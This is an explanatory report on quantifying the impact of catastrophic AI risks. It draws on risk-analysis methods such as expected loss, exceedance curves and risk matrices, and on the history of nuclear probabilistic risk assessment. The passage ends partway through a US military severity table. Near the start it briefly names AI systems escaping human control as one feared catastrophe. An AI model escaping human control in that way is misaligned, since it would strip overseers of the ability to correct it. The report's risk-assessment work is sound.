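# Measuring the impact of catastrophic AI risks: casualties, financial loss, duration and containment

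## Likelihood, impact and the dimensions of impact

To assess a risk is to estimate how likely a harmful event is and how much harm it would do. The likelihood of an event is its probability in a stated period, or the number of times it is expected to happen per year. Its impact, which engineers often call "consequence" or "severity", is the harm it does if it happens. Nuclear and aviation regulators have worked with both quantities for decades, and usually have at least some record of past failures.

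*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes a catastrophic risk as one of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Researchers worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks, AI systems that help someone build a biological weapon, and systems that escape human control. None of these has yet caused harm on that scale.

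Part of the demand for numbers comes from policy. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds above which they would treat severe risks as intolerable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that such a threshold should ideally specify a likelihood and an amount of harm. For example, a company might require that the chance of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of economic damage not rise by more than Y percentage points. Setting X requires a measure of impact. Koessler et al. also thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to be the main basis for decisions, and advised companies to rely mainly on thresholds for what a model can do.

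### Three questions

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave the definition that risk analysts still start from. To analyse a risk, on their account, is to answer three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what follows? The answer takes the form of a list. Each line describes one scenario, *s*, with its probability, *p*, and the amount of damage it would do, *x*. The risk is the whole list:

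R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (sₙ, pₙ, xₙ)}

Impact is the third entry on each line.

Kaplan and Garrick separate frequency from probability, which allows the second entry, likelihood, to be estimated even for events without precedent. A frequency can be counted over repeated trials, while a probability measures a state of knowledge. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.632 is as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing a number no higher than 632, blindfolded, from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. On this view, probabilities are meant for situations where data are lacking.

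A harder complaint is that the list of scenarios can never be complete. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government analysis of nuclear accidents, had worried about scenarios its analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick reply by adding a line for "other" scenarios and estimating its frequency from all the years of operation in which none has occurred. This is a fair answer for likelihood but a much weaker one for impact, because an uneventful record gives some reason to think that an unforeseen accident is rare and hardly any reason to think that it would be small.

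### Expected loss

The simplest way to turn the list into one figure is to multiply each amount of harm by its probability and add up the products:

expected loss = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

Suppose one risk kills one person every year, and another kills 1,000 people at once, on average once in 1,000 years. Both have an expected loss of one death per year (1 × 1 = 1 and 0.001 × 1,000 = 1), but they differ in almost every other way.

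| | One death every year | 1,000 deaths once in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | 1 death | 1 death |
| Chance of any deaths in a given year | 100% | 0.1% |
| Chance that 50 years pass without a death | 0% | about 95% |
| Deaths in the worst year | 1 | 1,000 |

Someone who had kept records for 50 years would know the annual death well and would probably have no sign of the disaster.

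Kaplan and Garrick therefore object to the common formula that risk is probability times consequence, and prefer "probability *and* consequence". People disagree about whether the difference between the two risks in the table should affect a decision. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define catastrophe aversion as a preference, between risks with the same expected number of deaths, for the one whose possible death tolls are less spread out. They quote the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who compared three problems: a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths, a 50% chance of 400 deaths, and the certainty of 200. All three have an expected loss of 200 deaths. Sunstein would give priority to the one that could kill 200 million, because losing about two-thirds of the US population would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people.

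Most survey respondents do not share the preference. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich tabulate, 13 show the opposite preference, three show catastrophe aversion and three are mixed. But the choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 lives. Answers also depend heavily on wording. In a problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people, 78% of respondents chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths, and 72% chose the safe option when they were described as lives saved. These results are therefore weak evidence about how to value harms in the millions. A decision-maker with either attitude still needs to know the spread of possible outcomes, which expected loss does not show.

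### Exceedance curves

An exceedance curve keeps that information. Its horizontal axis gives an amount of harm, and its height at each point gives the likelihood of at least that much harm. When the harm is a number of deaths, engineers call it an FN curve.

To draw a risk curve, an analyst sorts the scenarios by impact and adds up their likelihoods, starting from the worst. TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, works through a system with two possible accidents. One kills 10 people and has a probability of 0.01 per year, and the other kills 100 and has a probability of 0.001 per year. The annual chance of 100 or more deaths is 0.001, and the chance of 10 or more is 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011. The curve stays at 0.011 up to 10 deaths, drops to 0.001 and stays there up to 100, then falls to zero. The area under it is (10 × 0.011) + (90 × 0.001) = 0.2, which is the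 expected number of deaths per year. The curve therefore gives the expected loss as well as the chance of reaching each death toll.

For the two risks in the table, one curve has a height of 1 and ends at a single death, while the other has a height of 0.001 and extends to 1,000 deaths. The curves enclose the same area, and they cross. Kaplan and Garrick point out that when curves cross, nobody can simply say that one risk is bigger. Ranking them requires a further judgement about how much worse a large accident is than many small ones. A regulator can make that judgement in advance by drawing a limit line on the graph. The calculated curve should then stay below the line, as TU Delft's *Safety Standards* explains. Koessler and colleagues report that regulators who set risk thresholds for deaths more often use several pairs of likelihood and severity than a single value.

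A single curve is not enough if the likelihoods behind it are uncertain. Kaplan and Garrick's full definition of risk therefore uses a family of curves, each with a level of confidence. For example, the 90% curve gives a frequency at 1,000 deaths, and the analyst is 90% confident that accidents killing at least that many people happen no more often than that. The curves may lie close together for a well-understood machine, but they would probably be far apart for AI, so showing only the middle curve would give a false impression of precision.

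### The risk matrix

Many assessors lack the numbers for a curve, so they use a risk matrix instead. This is a grid with categories of likelihood along one side and categories of impact along the other. The impact categories form a severity scale, an ordered set of levels that might run from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high, often in traffic-light colours. The assessor picks a likelihood category and an impact category and reads the rating in the cell where they meet.

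The risk analyst Anthony Cox, the best-known critic of the method, showed that its coarse cells can put risks in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes one of his examples, which uses the matrix in a US military safety standard. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency category. The one-ounce spill has negligible severity and is rated a medium risk, while the 10-pound spill has marginal or even critical severity and is rated high. Yet over a week the small leak spills 1 × 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the leak with the higher rating. The ranking is wrong because the top frequency category covers both once a week and 840 times a week.

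Risks in the same cell of a risk matrix can also differ widely in expected loss. Koessler and colleagues give a likelihood of 1–5% and an impact of 10,000–100,000 fatalities as example ranges. A risk in the cell that combines them could have an expected loss of anywhere from 100 to 5,000 deaths.

The blog Eight to Late (2009), in a walk through Cox's proof, explains that the matrix performs worst when likelihood tends to fall as impact rises. A random ranking can then do better. The matrix puts the two leaks in the wrong order every time, while a coin toss would get them right half the time. Disasters commonly follow this pattern, since small ones are frequent and large ones rare, so the objection is a serious one for ranking catastrophic risks.

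Some assessors try to gain precision by numbering the categories and multiplying the numbers. Krisper objects that multiplication is meaningless here because the categories form an ordinal scale, which gives their order but not the distances between them. With five levels numbered 1 to 5, a hazard with very high likelihood and very low impact scores 5 × 1 = 5, below a hazard with medium likelihood and low impact, which scores 3 × 2 = 6. With the levels numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, a scheme that Krisper also lists, the same two hazards score 16 and 8, which reverses their order.

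Krisper advises giving up risk matrices altogether and estimating real quantities with their uncertainties. This may go too far. A sensibly designed matrix never ranks one risk below another that is both less likely and less harmful, and where data are scarce, such a rough sorting may be all that anyone can defend. But a matrix cannot show how much worse one risk is than another, which decision-makers usually need to know when deciding how much to spend on safety.

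### What makes a harm measurable

All these methods assume that somebody has already worked out the amount of harm, *x*. To work out *x*, an assessor needs a unit, a rule for what counts, a time window, and a comparison case in which the event does not occur.

Suppose a cyberattack disables the computers of a hospital group for two weeks, and 130 patients die in its hospitals that month. In an ordinary month 100 would have died, so the impact, measured in deaths, is 30. Ambulances take other patients to neighbouring hospitals, which become overcrowded and have 12 more deaths than usual. If the boundary includes those hospitals, the impact is 42 deaths. Delayed cancer diagnoses cause another 20 deaths over the next five years, so extending the window from one month to five years raises the total to 62. Each of the three figures is correct for its own boundary and window, and readers need to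 know both to interpret it.

An impact can be measured in a standard unit without the measurement reflecting how much harm was done. TU Delft gives the example of a flooded wetland. Its area in square kilometres is easy to measure, but the same area can represent very different amounts of damage depending on how quickly the habitat recovers.

Assessing AI risk involves a second comparison, separate from the one in the hospital example. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour et al., 2025) recommends that assessors compare a scenario in which people have AI assistance with the same scenario without it. Researchers do this in "uplift" studies, where they might test how much further people get on a dangerous task with a model than with an internet search. These studies measure how much the AI adds to the risk, not how bad the event would be. If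 criminals would have carried out the hospital attack just as successfully without AI, the AI added nothing to the risk, but the attack still killed 62 people. The paper also warns that a developer who compares each new model only with models already on the market can find a small increase every time while the total risk keeps climbing.

An event can also cause several kinds of harm. The US National Academies have noted that a single summary figure can be unsatisfying to people who want to consider different kinds of injury or death separately. Kaplan and Garrick allow for this by letting *x* hold several numbers, such as lives lost and property destroyed, which turns the curve into a surface. They show one for transporting spent nuclear fuel 1,000 miles by train, where the two quantities are the number of people exposed and the radiation dose each receives. An impact dimension is any kind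 or property of harm that an assessor measures separately in this way.

### Dimensions proposed for AI

Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed aviation, medicine, nuclear power and chemical manufacturing for methods that might apply to AI. They found no single approach that fits every industry, but most industries describe the harms and set scales for them. They give the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which evaluates a medical device's safety by considering how likely the device is to malfunction, how likely a malfunction is to harm the patient, and how many patients are exposed. With invented figures of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10 and 200,000 patients, the expected number of people harmed would be 20.

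Some hazards, such as chemical spills, damage health fairly directly, but a dangerous capability in an AI model usually does harm only after somebody has used it, obtained materials or access, and got past whatever defences exist. Each step adds to the estimate another number that nobody knows well.

Raman and colleagues recommend graded scales for measuring impact. A scale for deaths might have levels of 0–10, 11–100 and so on, and a scale for property damage might run from a million dollars to many billions. If each level is ten times as large as the one before, seven levels are enough to reach 10 million deaths. The AI harm framework of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, uses such a logarithmic scale. These scales are convenient but coarse, since 11 deaths and 100 deaths fall on the same level.

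Raman and colleagues also discuss a 2025 workbook that applies "probabilistic risk assessment" to AI. In nuclear engineering, the phrase means breaking accidents into sequences of events and estimating the likelihood and impact of each sequence. They describe the AI version as a multidimensional risk matrix, so at least some of Cox's objections apply to it. They find it useful but are not ready to recommend using it or any other framework alone.

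Raman and colleagues' long list of possible measures of impact includes injuries, casualties, damage to infrastructure, property and the environment, breaches of privacy, discrimination, threats to human rights, the decline of democratic norms and the loss of trust in society. Unlike the early entries, the last few have no natural units, and a survey score for trust might be a poor measure of it. They expect the choice of measure to matter, because people who measured harm by quality of life would accept different risks from people who counted deaths.

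The list does not include duration or containment. Raman and colleagues come closest to them in two recommendations. The first, taken from Koessler and colleagues, is to set stricter thresholds when a harm could appear within a shorter period. But how quickly a harm appears is different from how long it lasts. For example, a power grid can fail in a minute and take months to repair. The second is to deal first with risks against which few defences are available. This is related to containment, but it does not distinguish defences that prevent an event from those that limit it afterwards.

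Chin comes at the problem from another side and describes each catastrophic AI risk by seven dimensions. Five of them say where a risk comes from and how it develops:

- intent: whether someone means to do harm
- competency: whether the AI does harm by succeeding or by failing
- entity: whether humans, AIs or both are the source
- polarity: whether one agent or several are involved
- linearity: whether the causes form a simple chain or interact

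Only reach and order concern the effects. Reach is "internalized" if the consequences fall mainly on those directly involved in the activity, and "externalized" if they spill over to others. Order separates direct effects, such as mass unemployment, from their knock-on effects, such as the political instability that might follow.

These two dimensions help an assessor ask who else might suffer and what might come next. They are categories, though, so even a correct rating would be the same for 50 deaths and 50 million. Chin's paper lists the consequence of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as mass injury and loss of lives, yet rates the reach as internalized and the order as first. The internalized rating seems inconsistent with the definition, because most victims of a released pathogen would have had no part in the activity that produced it.

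Other lists that Chin summarises come closer to what an impact assessment needs. One taxonomy of AI harms includes severity, geographic scale, reversibility, recurrence and timeframe. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI considers factors including whether a risk has high velocity, whether its effects compound or cascade, and whether they are difficult or impossible to reverse. Reversibility and timeframe relate to duration, and assessors could measure both in days or years. Velocity and cascading relate to containment. To measure them, an assessor would first have to choose what to count, such as infected people, compromised computers or failed power stations, and then measure how fast the count grows after containment efforts begin.

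## How nuclear safety measures the consequences of an accident

Nuclear engineers have spent half a century quantifying disasters that had rarely or never happened. Assessors of AI risk face the same difficulty, but understand less about how the system works. The engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which works through possible accidents one sequence of events at a time. When the US Atomic Energy Commission was planning the first full PRA, earlier estimates of accident probabilities were wildly inconsistent. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that Stephen Hanauer, one of the commission's safety officials, accepted the plan but was troubled by it, wondering, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

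The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has regulated US reactors since 1975. Its *Level 3 PRA Project* describes three levels of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Level 1 follows an accident as far as damage to the reactor core, Level 2 as far as a release of radioactive material, and Level 3 as far as harm to people, land and the economy. Levels 2 and 3 each use the results of the level before.

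### Level 1: damage to the core

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown because its radioactive atoms keep decaying. Without cooling, the fuel can melt. Analysts start from an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, and draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails in one of every 100 breaks. This sequence damages the core once in 100,000 years on average (0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year).

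The 1 in 100 comes from a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its causes. Suppose the plant has two emergency pumps, either of which could cool the core, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 100. But if the pumps share a power supply that fails one time in 20, the cooling fails about six times in 100. Engineers call this a common cause failure, and an analyst who missed it would underestimate the chance of core damage by a factor of six.

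The core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all such sequences. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, an NRC report (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), collected estimates for 61 US reactors. They range from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 per year and average about 1 in 20,000. For a fleet of about 100 reactors, the average implies a 0.5% chance of core damage somewhere in the country each year, or about 5% over ten years.

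Core damage, by definition, affects enough of the core that people outside the plant would be harmed if the radioactive material escaped. It can therefore occur without harming the public.

### Level 2: release from the containment building

The containment building is an almost leaktight structure around the reactor. If the fuel melts, water sprays and filters remove radioactive material from the air inside, and more of it settles on the walls and floor. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) assumed that the building would eventually fail after a core melt because molten fuel would melt through the concrete floor. The soil below would then trap much of the material. A rupture soon after the melt is far more dangerous, because less material has settled and fewer people have left the area.

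Analysts estimate the probability that the containment building fails, given core damage. They describe the release by its source term, meaning which substances escape, how much of each, when, and with how much energy. Energy matters because a hot plume rises higher and can travel further. Analysts measure amounts in terabecquerels (TBq), each equal to a trillion radioactive decays per second. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity in about eight days and mainly threatens the thyroid gland, while caesium-137 takes about 30 years to lose half and can contaminate land for decades.

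Level 2 also gives the large early release frequency, which covers rapid, uncontrolled releases that happen before evacuation and other protective measures take effect, when radiation could still kill people within months. Whether a release is "early" therefore depends on the emergency response. The same release could count as early at a plant whose only evacuation road is congested but not at one whose neighbours have already left. Countries also define "large" differently. Siu and colleagues report that Finland and Canada set the threshold at 100 TBq of caesium-137 and the United Kingdom at 200 TBq, while the US definition has no numerical threshold.

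For 55 US reactors, the average large early release frequency is about 4 in a million per year. Dividing this by the average core damage frequency gives 0.08, so about one core-damage accident in 12 would lead to a large early release. This estimate is rough because the two averages cover different groups of reactors and the results vary widely between plants.

### Level 3: deaths and costs

Level 3 starts from the source term and follows the material to the people it reaches. The NRC does this with a computer code called the MELCOR Accident Consequence Code System, or MACCS. Such codes combine the release with local weather, population, land use and emergency plans to simulate how the plume spreads, how much radiation people receive and how many become ill or die. Since nobody knows the weather on the day of a future accident, analysts run the same release under many weather conditions.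 The codes also estimate the costs of evacuation, relocation, lost property and decontamination.

Suppose a release gives everyone in its path a dose of 0.1 sieverts, and each sievert raises a person's chance of dying of cancer by five percentage points. Each exposed person then has an extra 0.5% chance of a fatal cancer. Nine times out of ten, the wind blows over farmland and small towns with 100,000 inhabitants in total, and 500 of them later die of the resulting cancers. One time in ten, it blows over a city of 1.1 million people and causes 5,500 deaths. The average is (0.9 × 500) + (0.1 × 5,500) = 1,000 deaths. If half the people leave before the plume arrives, the death tolls and their average halve.

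A dose of 0.1 sieverts is far too small to kill anyone quickly. Early deaths require several sieverts in a short time, so a modest reduction in the release, or a few hours' warning, can prevent all of them. The cancer estimate, by contrast, assumes that risk is proportional to dose, however small, so tiny doses to millions of people can add up to many deaths. Scientists still disagree about whether this proportionality holds at very low doses.

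With these numbers, the whole chain is short:

0.00001 core-damage accidents per year × 0.1 chance of a large release × 1,000 later cancer deaths = 0.001 expected deaths per year

This plant would have a large release about once in a million years. An exceedance curve would show a 1 in a million chance per year of at least 500 deaths, and a 1 in 10 million chance per year of at least 5,500.

Multiplying averages in this way can give the wrong answer if one cause affects several steps. Suppose half of the core-damage accidents start with a pump failure, after which the containment building fails 2% of the time and a release causes 200 deaths. The other half start with an earthquake, which can crack the building and block the roads, so the building fails 18% of the time and a release causes 1,800 deaths. The averages are still 10% and 1,000 deaths, but the expected loss is now 0.00001 × [(0.5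 × 0.02 × 200) + (0.5 × 0.18 × 1,800)] = 0.00164 deaths per year, 64% higher than multiplying the averages gives. Analysts avoid this error by carrying each sequence, or group of similar sequences, through all three levels before adding up the results.

### The US safety goals

In 1986 the NRC set goals for how small these risks should be. Nuclear power should not add significantly to anyone's risk of death or illness, and its risk to society should be no greater than that of competing ways to generate electricity. The NRC supported these goals with two numerical objectives. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of prompt death that an average person near the plant faces from other causes, and the plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to the local risk of dying of cancer.

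The *Reactor Safety Study* put an average American's chance of dying in an accident at about 1 in 1,600 per year, and 0.1% of that is 1 in 1.6 million. In practice, analysts use limits of 1 in 2 million per year for prompt deaths within a mile of the plant's boundary and 1 in 500,000 per year for cancer deaths within 10 miles. If 100,000 people lived within 10 miles, the cancer limit would allow 0.2 expected deaths per year, 200 times the result of the chain above.

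Both objectives concern the risk to an average individual, so a plant beside a city has the same limits as a plant in a desert. Contaminated land and financial loss do not count towards either. If a city were evacuated in time, an accident might kill hardly anyone and barely affect the calculated risk, even if the evacuation lasted for years.

Only a Level 3 PRA can test a plant against the two objectives directly, but most US PRA work concentrates on Level 1. The NRC therefore uses core damage frequency as a substitute for the cancer objective and large early release frequency as a substitute for the prompt-death objective. Its guidance treats a change to a plant as small if it raises core damage frequency by less than 1 in a million per year. Much of everyday nuclear regulation relies on PRA in this way, without calculating how many people an accident would kill.

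### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the *Reactor Safety Study*, which took three years, involved about 60 people and cost four million dollars. At the time, US commercial reactors of the water-cooled types the study covered had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year) without any fuel melting. Rasmussen's team therefore had to estimate the risk from the failure rates of parts. Its figure for serious accidents in a fleet of 100 reactors works out to about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year.

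The executive summary put the annual chance of dying in a nuclear accident at 1 in 5 billion for someone living near a reactor, compared with 1 in 2 million for lightning. It also estimated that non-nuclear events such as fires, dam failures and air crashes were about 10,000 times as likely as nuclear accidents to kill large numbers of people. The team put the uncertainty at a factor of four either way for the number of deaths and a factor of five for the probability. If both estimates were off by that much in the same direction, the expected loss could be 20 times too high or too low.

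The summary's charts of deaths counted only people who would die soon after the accident, because the team said it had no comparable long-term figures for other kinds of disaster. That is understandable, but the main effect of a nuclear accident may be cancer decades later, so leaving out later deaths made nuclear accidents look less deadly in the comparison.

In 1977 the NRC appointed a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, approved of the basic method and called the study a substantial advance. They could not tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the error bounds were much too narrow. The data were sparse, some of the statistics were wrong, and the analysts had not dealt adequately with common cause failures.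 The study also gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as they had done during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, and this omission would tend to make the estimated risk too high.

The panel was also unconvinced by the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added almost nothing to the risk. It wanted better models of how radioactive material spreads and how radiation affects health. It found the calculations too hard to follow for outside experts to review them properly, and it said the executive summary described the report poorly and understated both the consequences and the uncertainty. In a footnote, one member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that the probability of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience.

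The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, had also reviewed the study. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study's figures were probably pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four. Lewis and his colleagues had declined to make any such claim. In *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but said there was no way to measure whether they were.

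In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. In a statement quoted by the campaign group WISE International, it said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall accident risk reliable. Analysts kept using the method and gradually filled its gaps. They built detailed models of fires, which the study had treated only briefly, and used them for the Zion and Indian Point plants. After French analysts found in 1990 that reactors could be about as dangerous at low power or during shutdown as at full power, the NRC commissioned studies of those conditions.

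Narrow error bounds have been harder to fix. Siu and colleagues report that in most full studies from the 1980s, the upper estimate of core damage frequency was roughly ten or more times the lower one. Even those ranges mostly reflect uncertainty about inputs such as failure rates. They leave out errors in the models and events the analysts did not consider, such as sabotage.

### Why later studies gave different figures

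In 1982, Sandia National Laboratories' *Technical guidance for siting criteria development* examined where nuclear plants could be built. It modeled hypothetical releases, varying the source term, weather, population and emergency response. For the most severe release, the calculated toll was 92 early deaths at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and 45 at Surry in Virginia. At Indian Point, near New York City, it was around 50,000 in the worst weather.

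The 50,000 is an estimate of what would follow if a very large release happened in very bad conditions, but people have often quoted it as an estimate of risk. In the example of the farmland and the city, the corresponding figure would be 5,500 deaths, which doesn't account for the one-in-ten chance of that wind or the one-in-a-million chance of the release.

The NRC's next major study, NUREG-1150, brought back estimates of how likely accidents were. The NRC assessed five plants and estimated how often accidents would damage the core, how the containment buildings would perform, how much material would escape and what harm it would do. The study appeared as a draft in 1987 and in final form in 1990. A review committee led by Herbert Kouts praised the study's use of specialists from beyond the team that produced it.

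| Annual chance of death for an average individual near the plant | NRC limit | Surry | Peach Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early death | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 20 billion |
| Later cancer death | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 2.5 billion |

Both plants were comfortably within the limits on these estimates, by a factor of 25 in the closest case.

In 2007 the NRC started a new analysis of the same two plants, the State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA), which combined current information about the plants with local population data and emergency plans. The draft that preceded the final report, *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA) Report* (Chang, Schaperow and colleagues, 2012), found almost no risk of early death. The risk was zero in all but one scenario, according to the draft text quoted in *State of the art analysis of the potential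 consequences*, a post on the nuclear power blog Atomic Insights. The exception was a leak at Surry that bypasses the containment building, for which the risk was about 1 in 100 trillion.

A figure that small cannot be taken literally, because the chance that the model omits something important is far greater than 1 in 100 trillion. It is evidence only that early deaths are very unlikely if the accident unfolds as modelled. SOARCA also examined selected important scenarios, while a full PRA tries to add up all of them.

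The NRC attributes much of the fall to unrealistic assumptions in its older studies, which overestimated the damage to the core and the amount of material released, and modelled evacuation poorly. Plants and their emergency procedures had also improved. Slower and smaller releases give people time to leave and keep doses below the level that kills quickly, which would explain how the estimate of early deaths could fall from 92 to none.

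Estimates of cancer risk fell much less. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Study Shows the Serious Consequences of a Fukushima-Type Accident* used a 2010 draft of SOARCA that the group had obtained under freedom of information law. For people within 50 miles, the average risk of cancer death was only about three times lower than with the worst release in the 1982 study. This is compatible with the NRC's claim that the cancer risk was millions of times lower than the general US cancer risk, because the group compared the harm once an accident has happened, while the NRC also multiplied by the small chance of the accident.

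The Union of Concerned Scientists has also objected that plant risk assessments cover damage to the reactor core but ignore the used fuel stored in pools nearby. The *Reactor Safety Study* had considered releases from stored fuel and judged them unlikely and comparatively small. The NRC's latest Level 3 project, for a site with two reactors, covers stored fuel, shutdown conditions and accidents that affect both reactors at once.

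### The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990 to describe events that have happened, whereas a PRA estimates accidents that might happen. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Level 0 means the event had no safety significance.

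Assessors look at three things and give the event the highest level that any of them justifies:

- People and environment: the radiation doses, deaths and releases that the event caused. A dose above 10 millisieverts to a member of the public is enough for level 2, and a major release with widespread effects is level 7.
- Radiological barriers and control: damage and contamination inside the installation, even if little escapes. Severe damage to a reactor core is level 5.
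- Defence in depth: how many of the plant's safety provisions failed, even if nobody came to harm. This can justify level 3 at most.

In 2002, inspectors found that corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had left less than a centimetre of steel in part of the reactor vessel's lid. No radioactive material had escaped from the plant, but the event was rated level 3 on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). An INES level can therefore reflect harm that nearly happened, so two events on the same level may have very different impacts. AI developers have no agreed equivalent of physical safety barriers, such as the reactor vessel, to inspect.

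The scale also stops at 7. The table gives Siu and colleagues' estimates for the three best-known reactor accidents, along with each accident's INES level. Fukushima Daiichi had three damaged reactors, so some cells list a time for each, in the order Units 1, 2 and 3.

| | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iodine-131 released (TBq) | 0.55 | 1,200,000 | 130,000 |
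| Caesium-137 released (TBq) | no figure | 85,000 | 11,000 |
| Hours until core damage | 2 | about 0 | 4, 77, 42 |
| Hours until release | 3 | about 0 | 15, 109, 66 |
| Hours until evacuation began | 54 | 10.5 | 6 |
| INES level | 5 | 7 | 7 |

Chernobyl released about nine times as much iodine-131 as Fukushima, but the two accidents have the same rating. The geophysicist David Smythe proposed an open-ended alternative, log₁₀(20 × *R*), where *R* is the release in TBq of iodine-131 equivalent. The result depends on which substances are counted. For the iodine in the table alone, the formula gives 7.4 for Chernobyl, 6.4 for Fukushima and 1.0 for Three Mile Island. Smythe's own figure for Three Mile Island was 7.9, higher than his figure for Fukushima, presumably because he included other radioactive gases.

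### Predictions and experience

PRA has its best record with individual parts and systems, which fail often enough to provide data. Siu and colleagues report that the NRC compared its assumed failure rates with operating experience and found them broadly consistent. Predictions for whole safety systems agreed reasonably well with experience for four of the five types compared, and there was too little data to judge the fifth. Early analysts used expert judgement to estimate how often initiating events would occur, and later data showed that their estimates were too high.

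Estimates of how often core damage occurs are much harder to check. US reactors of the common light-water type had one such accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. At the average modern estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the expected number would have been about 0.2, and the chance of at least one accident about 17%. The one accident is therefore only weak evidence that the estimate is too low.

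The worldwide accident record appears to fit PRA's estimates less well. After Fukushima, several researchers divided the number of serious accidents by the years of reactor operation. In 2011, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council counted 11 accidents in 14,400 reactor-years, or about 1 in 1,300. A year later he left out the doubtful cases and put the rate at about 1 in 2,600. Another researcher counted only three accidents and arrived at about 1 in 5,000. The rates differ partly because the researchers defined a serious accident differently and partly because Fukushima can be counted as one accident or three. At the modern US average, the world's reactors should have had fewer than one core-damage accident in that time.

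Siu and colleagues object that counting past accidents treats all reactors as interchangeable, although designs, sites and regulators differ and plants have improved since the accidents. This is a good reason not to use the world average to license a particular US plant. It is a weaker defense of PRA, because PRAs that overlooked important causes of accidents would also give estimates below the observed accident rate. They accept that a large gap between the two should prompt analysts to re-examine their models.

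At Fukushima, an earthquake and tsunami disabled cooling at three reactors, so safety systems that might have seemed independent failed together. The *Reactor Safety Study* had considered tsunamis at US plants and judged the risk negligible because coastal plants had to withstand the largest waves that could be expected. That reasoning fails if the estimate of the largest wave is too low.

The study did better on Three Mile Island, because it had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk. In 1978 Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. Six months after their report, a small loss of coolant and mistakes by operators melted part of the core. The containment building held nearly all the iodine. Chernobyl had no comparable building, and its release began almost at once.

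Records of early deaths outside the plants fit the later studies better than the earlier ones. At Chernobyl, radiation killed workers and firefighters within months but no members of the public, even though evacuation began more than 10 hours after the release. At Fukushima, evacuation began about nine hours before the first release, and radiation sickness killed nobody. These two accidents do not refute the 1982 figures, which described a deliberately extreme case, but they make SOARCA's forecast of almost no early deaths more believable.

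The cancer forecasts may never be tested this way. Estimates of Chernobyl's eventual death toll range from about 4,000 to 27,000, and they come from models of dose and risk because nobody can tell which cancers the accident caused. Rasmussen's team warned in 1975 that even a large accident would raise cancer rates too little to stand out clearly from the normal rate. Researchers can use real accidents to check a nuclear PRA's predictions of the size of the release and the doses people receive, but probably not most of the deaths it predicts.

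## How aerospace safety measures the consequences of a failure

An air crash or a failed rocket launch does most of its harm within minutes, and investigators can usually count the dead. Aerospace engineers can therefore work out how bad an accident was more easily than nuclear engineers can. They still have to predict how often their machines will fail and who will be on board or on the ground below.

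### Severity categories in the US military standard

The US Department of Defense rates the severity of hazards in its equipment on a four-category scale. The table gives the thresholds in its standard, MIL-STD-882E, from the department's *System Safety* (2012). The current version is the September 2023 amendment, which GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists as Change 1.

| Category | Injury or illness | Environmental damage | Monetary loss |
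|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
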